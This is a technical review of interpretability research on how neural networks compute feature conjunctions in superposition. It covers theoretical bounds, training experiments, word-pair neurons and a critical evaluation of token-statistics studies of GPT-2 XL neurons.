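With two active features, the correct pair reads 1 and every other pair reads at most 1/3. A cutoff of 1/2 therefore computes all 28 ANDs correctly with half as many neurons as pairs. The readings of 1/3 are interference. The neuron ABCD responds equally to A and C and to A and B, so B's absence can be detected only from the other two neurons.

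Interference grows with the number of active features. When A, C, E and G are active, "A and B" reads 1 although B is absent, the same as when only A and B are active. No single cutoff gives the right answer for both inputs. All 16 pairs that contain exactly one of the four active features give the same false reading, so the errors come in a burst. *The Ball and the Box* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) shows that such bursts affect how large a layer must be. In its model, keeping the average number of errors near zero can take more dimensions than getting every output right with high probability, because a rare input can produce many errors at once.

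In the general construction, with d neurons, each feature connects to each neuron with probability log²m/√d. A pair of features then shares about log⁴m neurons, and each of these also connects to a given third feature with probability log²m/√d. This probability corresponds to the 1/3 in the small case, but it shrinks as the layer grows. Interference is worst when only one feature of the pair is active, because one other active feature can then make a shared neuron fire. Hänni and colleagues bound this error at roughly s²·log²m/√d. If neither feature of the pair is active, two other active features must connect to the same neuron for it to fire, and the bound falls to about s³·log⁴m/d.

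### How many neurons are enough

The required width depends on how the features reach the layer. If each feature has its own input, as in the example, the number of neurons need only grow as a power of log m. In a transformer, features arrive mixed together in the residual stream, so the layer must first estimate each one from overlapping directions, and the errors in these estimates add up. The theorem for this case gives √m neurons, up to logarithmic factors. The paper's abstract gives a looser figure of about m^(2/3), which is also the width that Hänni and colleagues need for deep networks. Deep networks need more width because errors would otherwise accumulate, so layers that compute ANDs alternate with layers that reduce the errors.

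For a million features, √m is 1,000 and m^(2/3) is 10,000, whereas one neuron per pair would take about 500 billion. These figures leave out the logarithmic factors. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, calculate that the factor log⁸m in the bound for separate inputs is about 25 billion for a million features. The bound also divides by ε², where ε is the allowed error. With ε = 0.1 and any constant factor taken as 1, the bound is 2.5 trillion neurons, more than the 500 billion needed with one neuron per pair. The theorem therefore describes how the number of neurons grows when m is very large, but doesn't show that a model of realistic size would save neurons this way. Shi and colleagues also note that the argument for deep networks is only a proof sketch, and it excludes a small fraction of inputs.

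Adler and Shavit (2024), in *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*, proved a lower limit on the number of neurons needed to compute many features. If one network design can compute any ordered list of M pairwise ANDs, depending on how its parameters are set, then the parameters must hold on the order of M·log M bits to distinguish all the possible lists. A layer with n neurons has about n² weights, so with a fixed number of layers and of bits per weight, n must be at least about √(M·log M). Equivalently, n neurons can compute at most about n²/log n such features. Storing M features takes only about log M dimensions, so a model may be able to represent far more features than it can compute.

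Hänni and colleagues compute about m²/2 ANDs with √m neurons. Shi and colleagues explain that this doesn't break the limit because the task is different. Computing all pairs is one fixed task, so the parameters don't have to record which pairs to compute. For the same reason, the limit doesn't apply to a single specialized function.

Adler and Shavit also describe a network that comes close to their limit, with about √M·log M neurons and no errors when at most two features are active. For features that take part in only a few ANDs, each AND has its own random set of neurons, and both features feed into the whole set. Every neuron in the set computes the same AND, and averaging them reduces the interference from other sets. For features that take part in many ANDs, each feature has its own set, and the network computes ANDs where the sets overlap, much as in the construction by Hänni and colleagues.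 The number of neurons needed grows exponentially with the number of features allowed to be active.

The two approaches also differ in how wide a logical circuit a deep network of width d can imitate, which is about d^1.5 in one case and nearly d² in the other. *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* (2026) links the higher figure to a cutoff after every stage, which removes small errors before they build up. Shi and colleagues argue that this can't be the full explanation, because a cutoff would also turn any reading with an error below 1/2 into an exact answer. The tasks and the allowed inputs differ as well.

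Real features may violate the assumptions behind all these results. Hänni and colleagues acknowledge that features can take more than two values and that it is unclear how many of them are sparse. They also say that their way of looking at neural computation "could turn out to be thoroughly confused".

### An AND that nobody trained

One of their theorems shows that a sufficiently wide layer with random weights already makes every pairwise AND available, so being able to read a conjunction from a model doesn't show that training produced it. An AND can be read by adding the outputs of neurons that both features push in the same direction and subtracting the outputs of those they push in opposite directions. If only one feature is active, the two groups respond equally on average and cancel. If both are active, their contributions reinforce each other in the first group and partly cancel in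 the second, so the first group has larger outputs.

A probe, a simple classifier trained on a network's activations, could therefore detect "weapon and kitchen tool" in a layer that never learned this combination, and later layers might not use it. To show that the model uses a conjunction, a researcher has to change it and observe the effect.

### What training finds

The constructions prove that suitable weights exist, but training may find different ones. Newgas (2025), in *Compressed Computation*, trained a small network on Universal-AND, the task of computing the AND of every pair of features. There were 100 features, three of them active at a time, and the network had 1,000 ReLU neurons for the 4,950 pairs. Each feature had its own input and a linear readout produced the ANDs, so only neurons were in short supply.

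In the trained network, every neuron read all 100 features rather than a small random subset. Each neuron's weights took only two values, typically 0.1 for about three quarters of them and −0.25 for the rest, in no apparent pattern. For any pair of features, the neurons therefore fall into four groups, according to their weights on the two features. The table shows each group's outputs, following Newgas's worked example with a bias of 0.05 and no other active features, along with its interaction contrast.

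| Weights for the two features | Neither | First only | Second only | Both | Contrast | Readout weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 and 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.25 | 0 | +4 |
| 0.1 and −0.25 | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0 | 0 | −0.10 | −4 |
| −0.25 and 0.1 | 0.05 | 0 | 0.15 | 0 | −0.10 | −4 |
| −0.25 and −0.25 | 0.05 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.05 | +4 |
| Weighted sum | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | |

In this example, the weighted sum is an exact AND, and the contrasts show that the whole joint effect comes from neurons that at least one of the features inhibits. Neurons that both features excite only add them, including the neurons that respond most strongly to both, where someone looking for a conjunction would naturally start.

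Other active features add noise to these outputs, and the readout reduces this noise by averaging over many neurons. Newgas estimates that the variance of the error is proportional to s²/d in the trained network and to s/(√d·log²m) in the sparse construction, so the trained solution is better when few features are active. The estimate relies on approximations that Newgas doesn't prove. The comparison also means little at the size of the experiment, because the sparse construction would hardly be sparse there. Its formula would connect each feature to about 67% of the neurons (using natural logarithms).

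Training the network with its first layer frozen at random values produced a similar readout, and the two-valued weights improved the loss only by a constant factor. Much of the ability to compute ANDs therefore came from mixing the features randomly, as the theorem about random layers predicts. Sparsity also affected whether networks learned a conjunctive or an additive solution to the same task. With 10 or more features active at once, and especially with no more neurons than features, some networks did not compute the AND. They instead produced about 0.4 for each active member of the pair, and so about 0.8 when both were active, which is purely additive.

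### Reading the combinations from the weights

Newgas's solution uses every neuron for every output, which makes individual ANDs hard to see. In *Towards Combinatorial Interpretability of Neural Computation*, Adler, Alistarh and Shavit (2025) got a more readable result by training networks on a different task, evaluating logical formulas. They then looked mainly at whether each weight was positive or negative. Their main example was a network with 16 inputs grouped into eight pairs, 16 hidden neurons and one output. It had to detect whether both members of at least one pair were present.

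Among the neurons with a positive weight to the output, neurons 0, 4, 6, 10, 12 and 15 had positive weights from both inputs 3 and 11, which form a pair, and neurons 0, 6, 8 and 14 had positive weights from both inputs 9 and 13. Negative biases kept these neurons mostly inactive unless both members of a pair were present. Adler and Shavit had designed the same arrangement by hand, with both features of an AND going to the same set of neurons.

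The sets overlap, which can produce false signals. Inputs 3 and 4 belong to different pairs but share two of these neurons, 0 and 4, so together they produce a weak signal that a pair is present. Neuron 3 counteracts this signal. It has positive weights from both inputs and a negative weight to the output, so it lowers the output when they occur together. For the true pair 3 and 11, its two input weights have opposite signs and largely cancel. A researcher who examined only the neurons that promote the answer would miss this correction.

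Adler and colleagues could recover the formula from the first-layer weights alone. They took the absolute value of every weight and matched each input with the input whose weights correlated most closely with its own. Absolute values help because the weights of paired inputs tend to have the same sign in neurons that raise the output and opposite signs in neurons that lower it. They repeated this with ten random formulas at each network size and amount of training data. Once a network had enough data to learn its formula well, the method almost always recovered all the pairs.

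The network had 16 neurons for eight pairs, enough for each pair to have its own, yet neuron 4 responded to four pairs. Adler and colleagues suggest that training is more likely to reach solutions in which pairs share neurons because there are many more such solutions.

They then tried harder formulas, with 32 inputs, groups of four features instead of two, and 16, 32 or 64 hidden neurons. Errors in training began to accumulate when the number of groups reached the number of neurons. The theoretical limit for pairs grows almost with the square of the number of neurons, so these networks may have handled far fewer groups than they could have. But the theory applies to much larger networks, and the experiment used one training procedure and only 20,000 examples per formula.

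The choice of loss function can also determine whether features share neurons in a network. *Compressed Computation under L⁴ Loss is likely Computation in Superposition* (2026) describes a network with 50 neurons trained to apply the ReLU function separately to each of 100 features. According to Shi and colleagues, training with the usual squared error produced a network that handled only half of the features. Raising the error to the fourth power penalizes large errors more heavily, and the network trained this way spread its errors over all 100 features. Each feature used five to seven neurons, and each neuron served 10 to 12 features. When the researchers moved one feature's activation pattern onto another feature's neurons, the second feature's output became the strongest in every pair they tested.

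An earlier version of this experiment seemed to show the same thing with squared error. Later work traced the apparent advantage to a term that unintentionally mixed the features in the target, and the advantage vanished when that term was removed. A low loss was therefore weak evidence until someone examined how the network achieved it. Each of these functions also takes only one feature, so the results show that trained neurons can be shared, but not that the neurons combine features.

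### An artificial language with known interactions

In the experiments so far, the task itself required a conjunction or had nothing to do with one. In *Everyone Was Right*, Houghton, Zhou and colleagues (2026) varied how much of a joint effect the task contained and measured how much of it a network represented. They were interested in words such as "walk", which can be a noun or a verb. A model might represent the verb "walk" as the sum of something common to all uses of "walk" and something common to all verbs. It might also represent an interaction, which is something specific to "walk" as a verb.

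Their artificial languages had 60 word forms, four grammatical classes and a vocabulary of 600 tokens. Each form appeared 24 times in each class, in a different context each time. The probability of the next token depended on the form, the class, the interaction between them, and the context. The researchers gave the first three relative strengths of 0, 0.5, 1 or 2 and the context 0.5, 2 or 6, then rescaled them so that the total stayed constant. They also varied the number of independent directions in the interaction from 4 to 177.

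The learner was a small MLP with one hidden layer of 8, 16, 32, 128 or 256 neurons. Some versions used ReLU and others had no nonlinear function. Five random starts for each combination gave 37,800 training runs, and 99.6% converged.

To measure the interaction, the researchers averaged the hidden layer's activations over the contexts of each form i in each class c and split the result into four parts:

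M[i,c] = μ + α(i) + β(c) + γ(i,c)

Here μ is the overall average, α(i) is what the form contributes in every class, and β(c) is what the class contributes for every form. The remainder, γ(i,c), is the interaction. With only two forms and two classes, γ is plus or minus a quarter of the interaction contrast, calculated for every neuron at once. The researchers reported the size of γ as a share of the squared length of α, β and γ together.

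Random differences between contexts could look like an interaction, so they estimated γ separately in each half of the data and counted only what the two estimates had in common. They tested the method on 252,000 sets of synthetic activations with known contents. In sets with at least 768 dimensions and 24 observations per combination, the method typically measured a true interaction share of 10.0% as 10.07%, and it falsely detected an interaction about 5% of the time when there was none.

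ReLU networks with wider hidden layers represented much more of the interaction. Each doubling of the width raised the ratio of the interaction's share to the rest by roughly 37%, according to the fitted statistical model. The number of directions in the interaction made little difference by itself, but narrow layers lost more of an interaction that needed many directions. Narrow layers also forced the form, class and interaction components to share directions. The form had the largest share at every width.

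The widest networks reproduced the languages closely, but the interaction usually remained a small part of their hidden activations. Across all ReLU networks, its median share was 2.8% when context played a minor role in the language and 0.4% when context dominated. The output weights can amplify a small component, so an interaction's size in a layer is a poor guide to whether the network learned it or how much it affects the output.

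The most relevant result for the two accounts is that the researchers detected an interaction in 45% of the ReLU runs on languages that had none, compared with the 5% expected by chance. The interaction was small, with a median share of 0.56% in the widest layer. Networks without a nonlinear function can't represent an interaction, and none did. Since the task never required an interaction, finding one in a real model isn't enough to show that the model learned a meaningful combination.

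Houghton and colleagues then applied the same measure to six pretrained language models with 125 million to 1.4 billion parameters. Three were Pythia models, which the research group EleutherAI released for studies of this kind, and three were OPT-BabyLM models, trained on roughly as much language as a child encounters. The researchers used 78 words that occur as both nouns and verbs, and 49 nouns that occur as both subjects and objects.

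| Share of the form, class and interaction components | Noun or verb | Subject or object |
|---|---|---|
| Word | 66–85% | 83–90% |
| Class | 4–8% | 5–10% |
| Interaction | 10–25% | 5–9% |

The interaction was below 1% at the input and grew through the layers. The table leaves out the effect of context, which accounted for 56–72% of all variation between tokens, while the interaction accounted for 2–8%.

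The researchers also tested whether the interaction contains information about the class. They removed the average difference between the classes and trained a probe to tell a word's noun uses from its verb uses. The probe was right 94% of the time in the largest Pythia model, compared with 50% for guessing. For subjects and objects, it was right 84% of the time. The models therefore represent differences between nouns and verbs that vary from word to word.

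These measurements come from the residual stream, which already contains the outputs of attention heads and many MLP layers. They can't show which neurons produced the interaction or whether later layers rely on it. Since the artificial networks developed unnecessary interactions, some of the interaction in the language models may also be a by-product of their nonlinear functions.

### Word-pair neurons

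Language models have to combine features to recognize a phrase. The tokens "social" and "security" mean something different together than apart, so an early layer needs to detect that one follows the other. In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) looked for neurons that do this in Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They trained probes that could use only a few neurons at a time, and tested 21 compound terms such as "prime factors" against pairs that contained just one of the two words.

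For each term, the researchers found many single neurons that separated it almost perfectly from these alternatives. But on a wider range of text, the same neurons responded to many unrelated phrases. One neuron in the smallest model fired on "prime factors" and also on part of "International Covenant". When they ran it on 10 billion tokens, 16 of its 20 strongest activations were on German words beginning with "Schönhe". Someone who looked only at those examples would have gotten a completely different idea of what the neuron does.

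For "social security", they found three neurons in the same layer that all responded to the phrase but otherwise responded mostly to different things. Each neuron responded more strongly to some unrelated text than to "social security", but the sum of their activations separated the phrase almost perfectly from every other token combination they observed. This summing closely resembles the averaging step in the construction that Hänni and colleagues published a year later. Word pairs are also well suited to this method because only one two-token phrase can end at any position, so no two of these features are present at the same position.

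A neuron that detects rare combinations should have large input weights and a strongly negative bias. As further evidence, Gurnee and colleagues found this pattern mainly in the first quarter of the layers. However, Tuomi's results show that the bias is an incomplete measure of a neuron's threshold.

Gurnee and colleagues point out that a simpler explanation is also possible when a group of neurons identifies a feature better than any one of them. Separate neurons for "living", "female" and "plays soccer" would together identify a living female soccer player, even though none of them responds to unrelated features. A probe that adds up their activations would succeed even if the model itself never combined them.

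More recently, Shabalin and Piotrowski tested word pairs on a much larger scale and found that neurons almost never single out a two-word phrase. Yet for 1,500 pairs from web text, the best neuron for each pair ranked a random example above a random counterexample 98.8% of the time on average. Consistent with the 2023 finding, neurons in newer models therefore seem to carry enough information to detect a phrase without being devoted to it.

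The exception was Gemma 4 26B A4B, a Google model that divides its MLP layers into many smaller networks, called experts, and uses only a few of them for each token. It has many more neurons than an ordinary model that takes similar compute to run. In 20.1% of cases, the chosen neuron activated most strongly on the right pair. With more neurons, a model may have less need to spread each combination over a group of neurons.

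## What token statistics from GPT-2 XL show

The word-pair results show that neurons can detect a combination, but they do not show which earlier neurons supply the parts. Pichat and colleagues studied that question using the connection lists that Bills and colleagues released for GPT-2 XL, along with lists of the tokens that most activate each neuron. They checked how often a neuron's top tokens are also top tokens for the neurons that feed into it, without changing the model or running new text through it.

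### Priming, attention and phasing

Pichat and colleagues treat each neuron as a category whose members are the tokens that activate it. Three influences determine which tokens become members, and each corresponds to one part of the weighted sum Σ(w·x) + bias. Categorical attention is the effect of the connection weights w, categorical phasing is the effect of the summation, and categorical priming is the effect of the upstream activation x. In priming, a token that strongly activates an upstream neuron tends to activate the downstream neuron too.

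Attention combines different groups of tokens into one category, like a union of sets. If one upstream neuron responds to "manager" and another to the football managers "Wenger", "Klopp" and "Mourinho", a downstream neuron with large weights from both can respond to all four. The groups need not be similar in meaning. In one example, one upstream neuron contributes "love" and "adore" while another contributes "hate" and "despise". In another, one contributes "manager" and another "ID", for no reason the researchers could see. Phasing instead selects the tokens that groups share, like an intersection. The weapons neuron and the kitchen neuron, for example, share "knife", "mortar" and "cleaver".

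*Synthetic Categorical Restructuring* (Pichat, Pogrund and colleagues, 2025) shows both patterns, union and intersection, in one second-layer neuron. GPT-4o, which the researchers used to label groups of tokens, described the neuron's category as "unverified assertions". The neuron shares "infamous" and "rumor" with one upstream neuron, and "accusation" and "charges" with another that responds to legal terms. These tokens widen the category, as in a union. "Claim" and "allegedly" are top tokens of both upstream neurons and a third, so they belong to the intersection.

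### Near-perfect correlations

Pichat and colleagues tested the three influences on all 6,400 neurons in layer 1, the second layer (numbering starts at 0). For each neuron, they ranked its core tokens, the 100 tokens with the highest average activation, from least to most activated. They also took the 10 neurons in layer 0 with the largest connection weights to that neuron. They then calculated rank correlations, which are 1 if two quantities always rise together and 0 if they have no consistent tendency to rise or fall together.

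| Influence | What they compared with a token's activation rank | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Priming | The token's activation, summed over the 10 upstream neurons | .94 |
| Attention | The summed weights of those upstream neurons that also have it as a core token | .999 |
| Phasing | The number of those upstream neurons that also have it as a core token | .976 on average within neurons |

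The phasing correlation was positive in 99.45% of neurons. Across all neurons together, it was .989.

These figures are very high, but the additive account predicts the phasing result as well as the conjunctive account does. Suppose that each upstream neuron with a given token among its core tokens adds 1 to the downstream neuron's input. Tokens shared with one, two and three upstream neurons then produce inputs of 1, 2 and 3, other inputs being equal, and the rank correlation is 1. If every pair of active upstream neurons adds another 0.5, the inputs become 1, 2.5 and 4.5, and the rank correlation is still 1. The rank correlation measures only whether activation rises with the number of upstream neurons, so it can't distinguish between the two accounts, which differ in how fast activation rises.

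The attention result is also not independent of the phasing result. A downstream neuron's 10 weights are the same for every token, so the summed weight differs between two tokens only because different upstream neurons have them as core tokens. If all 10 weights were 2, a token shared with three upstream neurons would score 6 and a token shared with five would score 10, so the attention score would be twice the phasing count. Real weights vary, but the more similar the 10 largest weights are, the closer the two measures are to being proportional.

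A comparison between upstream neurons is better evidence for attention, because it doesn't add up weights over several neurons. Among the 10 upstream neurons, those with larger weights shared more core tokens with the downstream neuron (a correlation of .989). These shared tokens were also spread over a wider range of downstream activation (.988), which Pichat and colleagues interpret as finer discrimination between tokens. A larger weight should widen this range, since multiplying by it stretches differences between activations.

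Averaging makes all these figures look stronger than the relationship in a single neuron. The priming and attention correlations are computed from averages over thousands of neurons at each activation rank. If the correlation within each neuron were only .1, with the same trend in every neuron and all other variation independent between neurons, averaging over 6,400 neurons would remove almost all of that other variation and raise the correlation to about .99. Pichat and colleagues also plot single neurons for priming and attention, and describe the relationship there as less pronounced. Their figure of .988 is the value that 10 averages give when one neighbouring pair is out of order, which suggests that it was computed from one average for each of the 10 weight ranks.

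The phasing figure of .976 is an average of correlations within neurons, so this objection doesn't apply to it directly. But it is surprisingly high if it describes individual tokens. Pichat, Pogrund and colleagues (2025) found in *The Process of Categorical Clipping* that 86% of the 64,000 pairs of connected neurons share fewer than six core tokens. Many of a neuron's 100 core tokens are therefore probably not core tokens of any of its 10 upstream neurons, and these tie at a count of zero. If 60 of the 100 tokens tie, a rank correlation can't exceed about .89, however orderly the others are. Leaving out the zeros wouldn't raise this limit much if most of the remaining tokens tie at a count of one. The .976 therefore probably also describes averages, such as the mean activation of all tokens with the same count.

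### The joint regression

To compare the three influences, Pichat and colleagues used them together in one linear regression to predict a token's activation rank. The standardized coefficients were .86 for the number of upstream neurons that share the token (phasing), .56 for the summed weights from those neurons (attention) and .65 for the token's summed activation in them (priming). Each coefficient is the predicted change in rank, in standard deviations, when that predictor rises by one standard deviation and the others stay the same.

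Pichat and colleagues conclude that the three influences are similarly important, but they describe the results as illustrative only. The regression's errors did not meet the usual statistical assumptions, and the researchers suspected collinearity, where predictors are too closely related for a regression to separate their effects reliably.

The published figures support that suspicion. If the reported r² values are squares of ordinary correlations, the three predictors individually explain 74%, 75% and 54% of the variance in activation rank. These add up to 203%, but uncorrelated predictors could explain at most 100% between them. The r² values also don't fit the coefficients. In an ordinary regression, if you multiply each predictor's standardized coefficient by its correlation with the outcome, the products add up to the share of variance that the whole regression explains. Here they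 add up to about 170%, which is impossible. So either the r² values aren't squared correlations, or they and the coefficients don't come from the same ordinary regression.

A more basic problem is that the regression includes the summed weights and the summed activations, but not the sum of weight times activation, which is what the neuron computes. Suppose two upstream neurons have weights of 3 and 1. A token with activations of 3 and 1 contributes 3·3 + 1·1 = 10, while a token with activations of 1 and 3 contributes 3·1 + 1·3 = 6. Both tokens have a count of 2, a summed weight of 4 and a summed activation of 4, so their inputs to the regression are identical.

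The missing quantity makes the coefficient for the count hard to interpret. If a summed weight of 4 and a summed activation of 4 both come from one upstream neuron, that neuron contributes 4·4 = 16. If they are split equally between two neurons, each contributes 2·2 = 4, for a total of 8. So if these neurons' contributions simply add, a higher count should go with *lower* activation when both sums are held constant. The regression instead gives the count the largest positive coefficient.

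Of all the results from these studies, this one fits plain addition least well. If the regression were sound, it would be a reason to take the conjunctive account seriously. But collinearity can easily give a coefficient the wrong size or sign, and the published figures are inconsistent. A token that activates many of the 10 upstream neurons probably also activates many others that the regression leaves out, and the regression would then attribute their input to the count. Only a comparison of tokens with the same total input could separate the effect of the number of active features from the effect of the amount they supply.

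### Whether priming and attention need phasing

Three follow-up studies use the same two layers and the same lists of tokens. The first examines what Pichat and colleagues call categorical clipping, in which a downstream neuron takes up only some of an upstream neuron's core tokens. They compare this to cutting a figure out of its background. For example, one downstream neuron takes "insurance", "coverage", "subsidy" and "deductible" from a more varied upstream list.

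Pichat and colleagues expected the core tokens that an upstream neuron shares with a downstream neuron to be more alike than the upstream neuron's core tokens as a whole. They measured likeness by the cosine similarity of the tokens' GPT-2 XL embeddings, where 1 means that two vectors point in the same direction and 0 means that they are perpendicular. In the 9,007 pairs of neurons that shared at least six core tokens, the shared tokens had an average similarity of .537, compared with .399 for all of the upstream neuron's core tokens. The shared tokens were more alike in 95% of pairs. This fell to 93% with embeddings from a model by Alibaba and to 68% with embeddings from BERT, an older Google model.

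Shared tokens therefore tend to be similar by most of these measures. This doesn't show that the connection between the neurons selected them, because the neurons in both layers also read the token embedding directly. Two neurons that respond to the same part of the embedding would share a group of similar tokens even if the weight between them were zero.

Pichat and colleagues also mapped the tokens in two dimensions and divided each map into quarters. In 87% of cases, the centre of the shared tokens lay in a different quarter from the centre of the remaining tokens. This result is weaker than it looks, because two points placed at random would fall in different quarters 75% of the time.

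In the restructuring study, Pichat and colleagues make their strongest claim, that priming and attention are not enough to make a token a core token of a downstream neuron. They consider two tokens that activate an upstream neuron equally strongly, only one of which becomes a core token of the downstream neuron. Priming can't explain the difference because the activation is the same, and attention can't explain it because both tokens use the same connection. They conclude that a token must generally also benefit from phasing, by activating another upstream neuron.

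The paper's evidence is that shared tokens do not occupy a narrow band of activation in the upstream neuron. For each group of shared tokens, it compares the average difference in activation between two tokens with the first quartile of these differences among all 100 core tokens, the value below which the closest quarter of pairs fall. The average is above this value in 88% of groups. But a randomly chosen group would nearly always be above it too, since only a quarter of all pairs are that close together. The result rules out that a downstream neuron typically takes up one narrow band of activation, but it doesn't show what determines which tokens the neuron takes up.

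The argument is partly correct. If two tokens receive the same contribution from one upstream neuron but only one of them strongly activates the downstream neuron, the rest of that token's input must be higher. A second upstream neuron could supply the difference, which would be phasing. The difference could also come directly from the embedding or from an attention head, or the other token could activate a neuron with a negative weight. Ordinary addition is enough to explain all of these cases.

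Phasing is not strictly necessary by Pichat and colleagues' own account either. A union of groups consists largely of tokens that a single upstream neuron contributes, and they give many examples of such tokens. They make the weaker claim that a token needs phasing "statistically", meaning that tokens with several sources of input are more likely to pass the cutoff for the top 100, as we would expect from a weighted sum.

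The restructuring study also found an average similarity of .45 between the groups of tokens that a downstream neuron takes from different upstream neurons. Pichat and colleagues interpret this as partial convergence, with phasing drawing the groups together and attention keeping them distinct. The result is weak evidence of how features combine, because some similarity is likely anyway among tokens that all strongly activate the same downstream neuron.

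The other result is that downstream categories differ from upstream ones. GPT-4o sorted the core tokens of each neuron into five groups, and in 99.8% of comparisons the tokens in an upstream group were more similar to each other than to those in a downstream group. But GPT-4o formed the groups by putting related tokens together, so almost any two neurons would probably give this result.

### Similarity to several groups at once

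Pichat, Campoli and colleagues (2024), in *Neuropsychology and Explainability of AI*, proposed that a neuron's most strongly activating tokens converge in meaning because its category consists of several overlapping groups. Pichat, Pogrund and colleagues (2025) develop this idea in *Polysemy of Synthetic Neurons* to explain why a neuron can respond to several unrelated things. In their view, the neuron takes a different group of tokens from each upstream neuron. Moderately activating tokens belong to one group each, so they have little in common. The most strongly activating tokens belong to several groups at once, which makes them more alike. The researchers offer this explanation as an addition to the idea of superposition, not a rival to it.

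If this is right, a neuron's most activated tokens should be close in meaning to several of its groups. To test this, the researchers calculated each core token's average cosine similarity to the tokens in each group, then averaged the results over all of the neuron's groups. They compared the 10 most activated core tokens with the 10 least activated. Only 614 of the 6,400 neurons shared enough tokens with their upstream neurons for this test.

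The difference went the predicted way in 78% of these neurons, compared with the 50% expected by chance. But it was small. Average similarity was .4265 for the most activated tokens and .3991 for the least activated, a difference of .0274. The reported effect size means that a token from the top 10 was closer to the groups than a token from the bottom 10 about 62% of the time. The difference was statistically significant in 22.8% of individual neurons, more than the 5% expected by chance, and a modest difference is hard to detect with only 10 tokens on each side. There seems to be a general tendency, but it is too weak to describe most neurons by itself.

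Part of the difference may come from comparing tokens with themselves. The groups consist of core tokens, and the method is described as comparing each token with "all tokens" in a group. A token in the group would then also be compared with itself, which gives a similarity of 1.

A neuron with four separate groups of 10 tokens would just meet the study's requirement of at least 40 different tokens. If tokens in the same group have a typical similarity of .537, as in the clipping study, including a token's similarity to itself raises its score for that group by (1 − .537)/10 ≈ .046, and its average over the four groups by about .012. If the most activated tokens belonged to one more group than the least activated, self-comparison would explain more than 40% of the .0274 difference. It would explain less with larger groups, so it probably doesn't account for the whole effect.

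The score also doesn't measure how many groups a token belongs to, which is what the hypothesis is about. A token with similarities of .9, .3 and .3 to three groups is close to one group, while a token with similarities of .5, .5 and .5 is equally close to all three. Both get the same score because their similarities average .5.

Pichat and colleagues partly address this by looking at each group separately. In 612 neurons with exactly three groups, they found rank correlations of .78 to .85 between a token's activation and its similarity to each group. But they first combined the 612 neurons into one average neuron, and averaging can create the pattern they were looking for. If one neuron's top token is close only to its largest group, and another's is close only to its smallest, the average top token is fairly close to both groups, although neither real token is. In a later analysis of how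 the groups relate to each other, they recognized that averaging might cause such effects and checked the analysis on several individual neurons.

Even if the tendency is real, addition would produce it. Suppose membership in each of three groups adds 1 to a neuron's input, and a token counts as a core token if its total is at least 1. Tokens with a total of 1 belong to one group each, so they are a mixture, while tokens with a total of 3 belong to all three groups. The neuron would look polysemantic near the cutoff and much more coherent at the top, without any interaction between the groups.

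### Averages over contexts and missing inputs

The activations in all of these studies are averages over many texts, but features can only combine if they are active at the same time. For example, "mortar" is a weapon in some texts and a kitchen tool in others, so its average activation can be high in both upstream neurons even if the two are never active on the same occurrence of the word. Neurons in layer 0 can already distinguish such contexts to some extent, because they receive information about the preceding tokens from that layer's attention heads. An overlap between two lists of core tokens is therefore not direct evidence of co-activation.

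The studies also leave out most of a downstream neuron's inputs. Of the 6,400 neurons in layer 0, they include only the 10 with the largest positive weights, which excludes all inhibition. They also omit the token embedding and the attention heads in both layers. These omissions could bias the results, because the omitted inputs are probably related to the number of active upstream neurons. For example, a token that fits a downstream neuron's category well will often activate several of the 10 upstream neurons and also reach the downstream neuron through its embedding. The embedding could then cause most of the activation even though the number of active upstream neurons appears to explain it.

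The embedding is a particularly plausible common cause in layers 0 and 1 because they are closest to it. It is therefore uncertain whether similar statistics from middle layers would show the same patterns.

### A description of categories

Pichat and colleagues do not propose a new operation. They derive all three influences from the weighted sum, and write that phasing occurs "due to the mathematical construction of the aggregation function", their term for the sum. Showing that addition predicts phasing is therefore no objection to their account. They aim to describe which tokens a neuron's category contains and where those tokens come from. They call the work exploratory, and usually describe the results as compatible with their hypotheses rather than as proof of them.

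Read this way, the account has some value, because "union" and "intersection" clearly describe two patterns that occur in the lists and help explain how a neuron can respond to a mixture of things and still have a coherent set of top tokens. The statistics also suggest that a neuron's 10 strongest connections are at least informative about its category, even if a shared embedding explains part of the relationship. This was not guaranteed, since each neuron has thousands of inputs and the top 10 could have been so minor that sharing tokens with them had no relation to downstream activation.

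But the defence doesn't cover everything they write. If phasing only means that several contributions add up to a larger total, it isn't a separate cause alongside priming and attention. Activation, weight and number then all describe one total, and asking which matters most is like asking whether length or width contributes more to the area of a field. The claim that priming and attention are insufficient without phasing has the same problem, because one upstream neuron with a large enough weight and activation can replace several smaller contributions. Words such as "resonance" and "echo" also suggest that the contributions strengthen each other, which none of these studies tests.

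The descriptive and conjunctive accounts are therefore separate claims. The token lists moderately support the descriptive account, although the correlations overstate its strength. They give almost no support to the conjunctive account, because an additive neuron would produce nearly all of the same patterns, and the one apparent exception comes from an unreliable regression.

### What a list of top tokens leaves out

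All of this evidence depends on reading a neuron's category from its core tokens. The 100 core tokens are only 0.2% of GPT-2's vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens. Pichat and colleagues cite Bricken and colleagues, who observed that neurons often seem to have a single meaning at their highest activations but several at lower ones. This is also why the German words at the top of one neuron's list, in the 2023 work on word pairs, gave a misleading picture of what that neuron detected.

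Among a neuron's top 100 tokens, activation is a poor guide to meaning. In *Intra-neuronal attention within language models*, Pichat, Pogrund and colleagues (2025) divided each neuron's core tokens into five groups by the similarity of their embeddings and tested whether the groups differed in average activation. The differences were significant in only 21% of the neurons they could test in layer 0 and 31% in layer 1. When GPT-4 formed the groups instead, the figures were 18% and 30%.

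The groups also overlapped heavily. The range between a group's lowest and highest activation contained, on average, 4.5 to 5.1 times as many core tokens as the group itself. Five equal groups would have 20 tokens each, so a factor of 5 means a typical group spans nearly the whole activation range. Pichat and colleagues describe the link between activation and meaning as "tenuous" and find it only among the most activated tokens.

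Haider and colleagues reached a different conclusion in 2025. According to Pichat and colleagues, they found that the concepts a neuron responds to occupy distinct ranges of activation with little overlap. The two results may be compatible, because Haider and colleagues measured activations on texts from several classification datasets, while Pichat and colleagues looked only at the top 100 tokens in two early layers. A neuron's concepts could be well separated over its full activation range and still be thoroughly mixed near the top.

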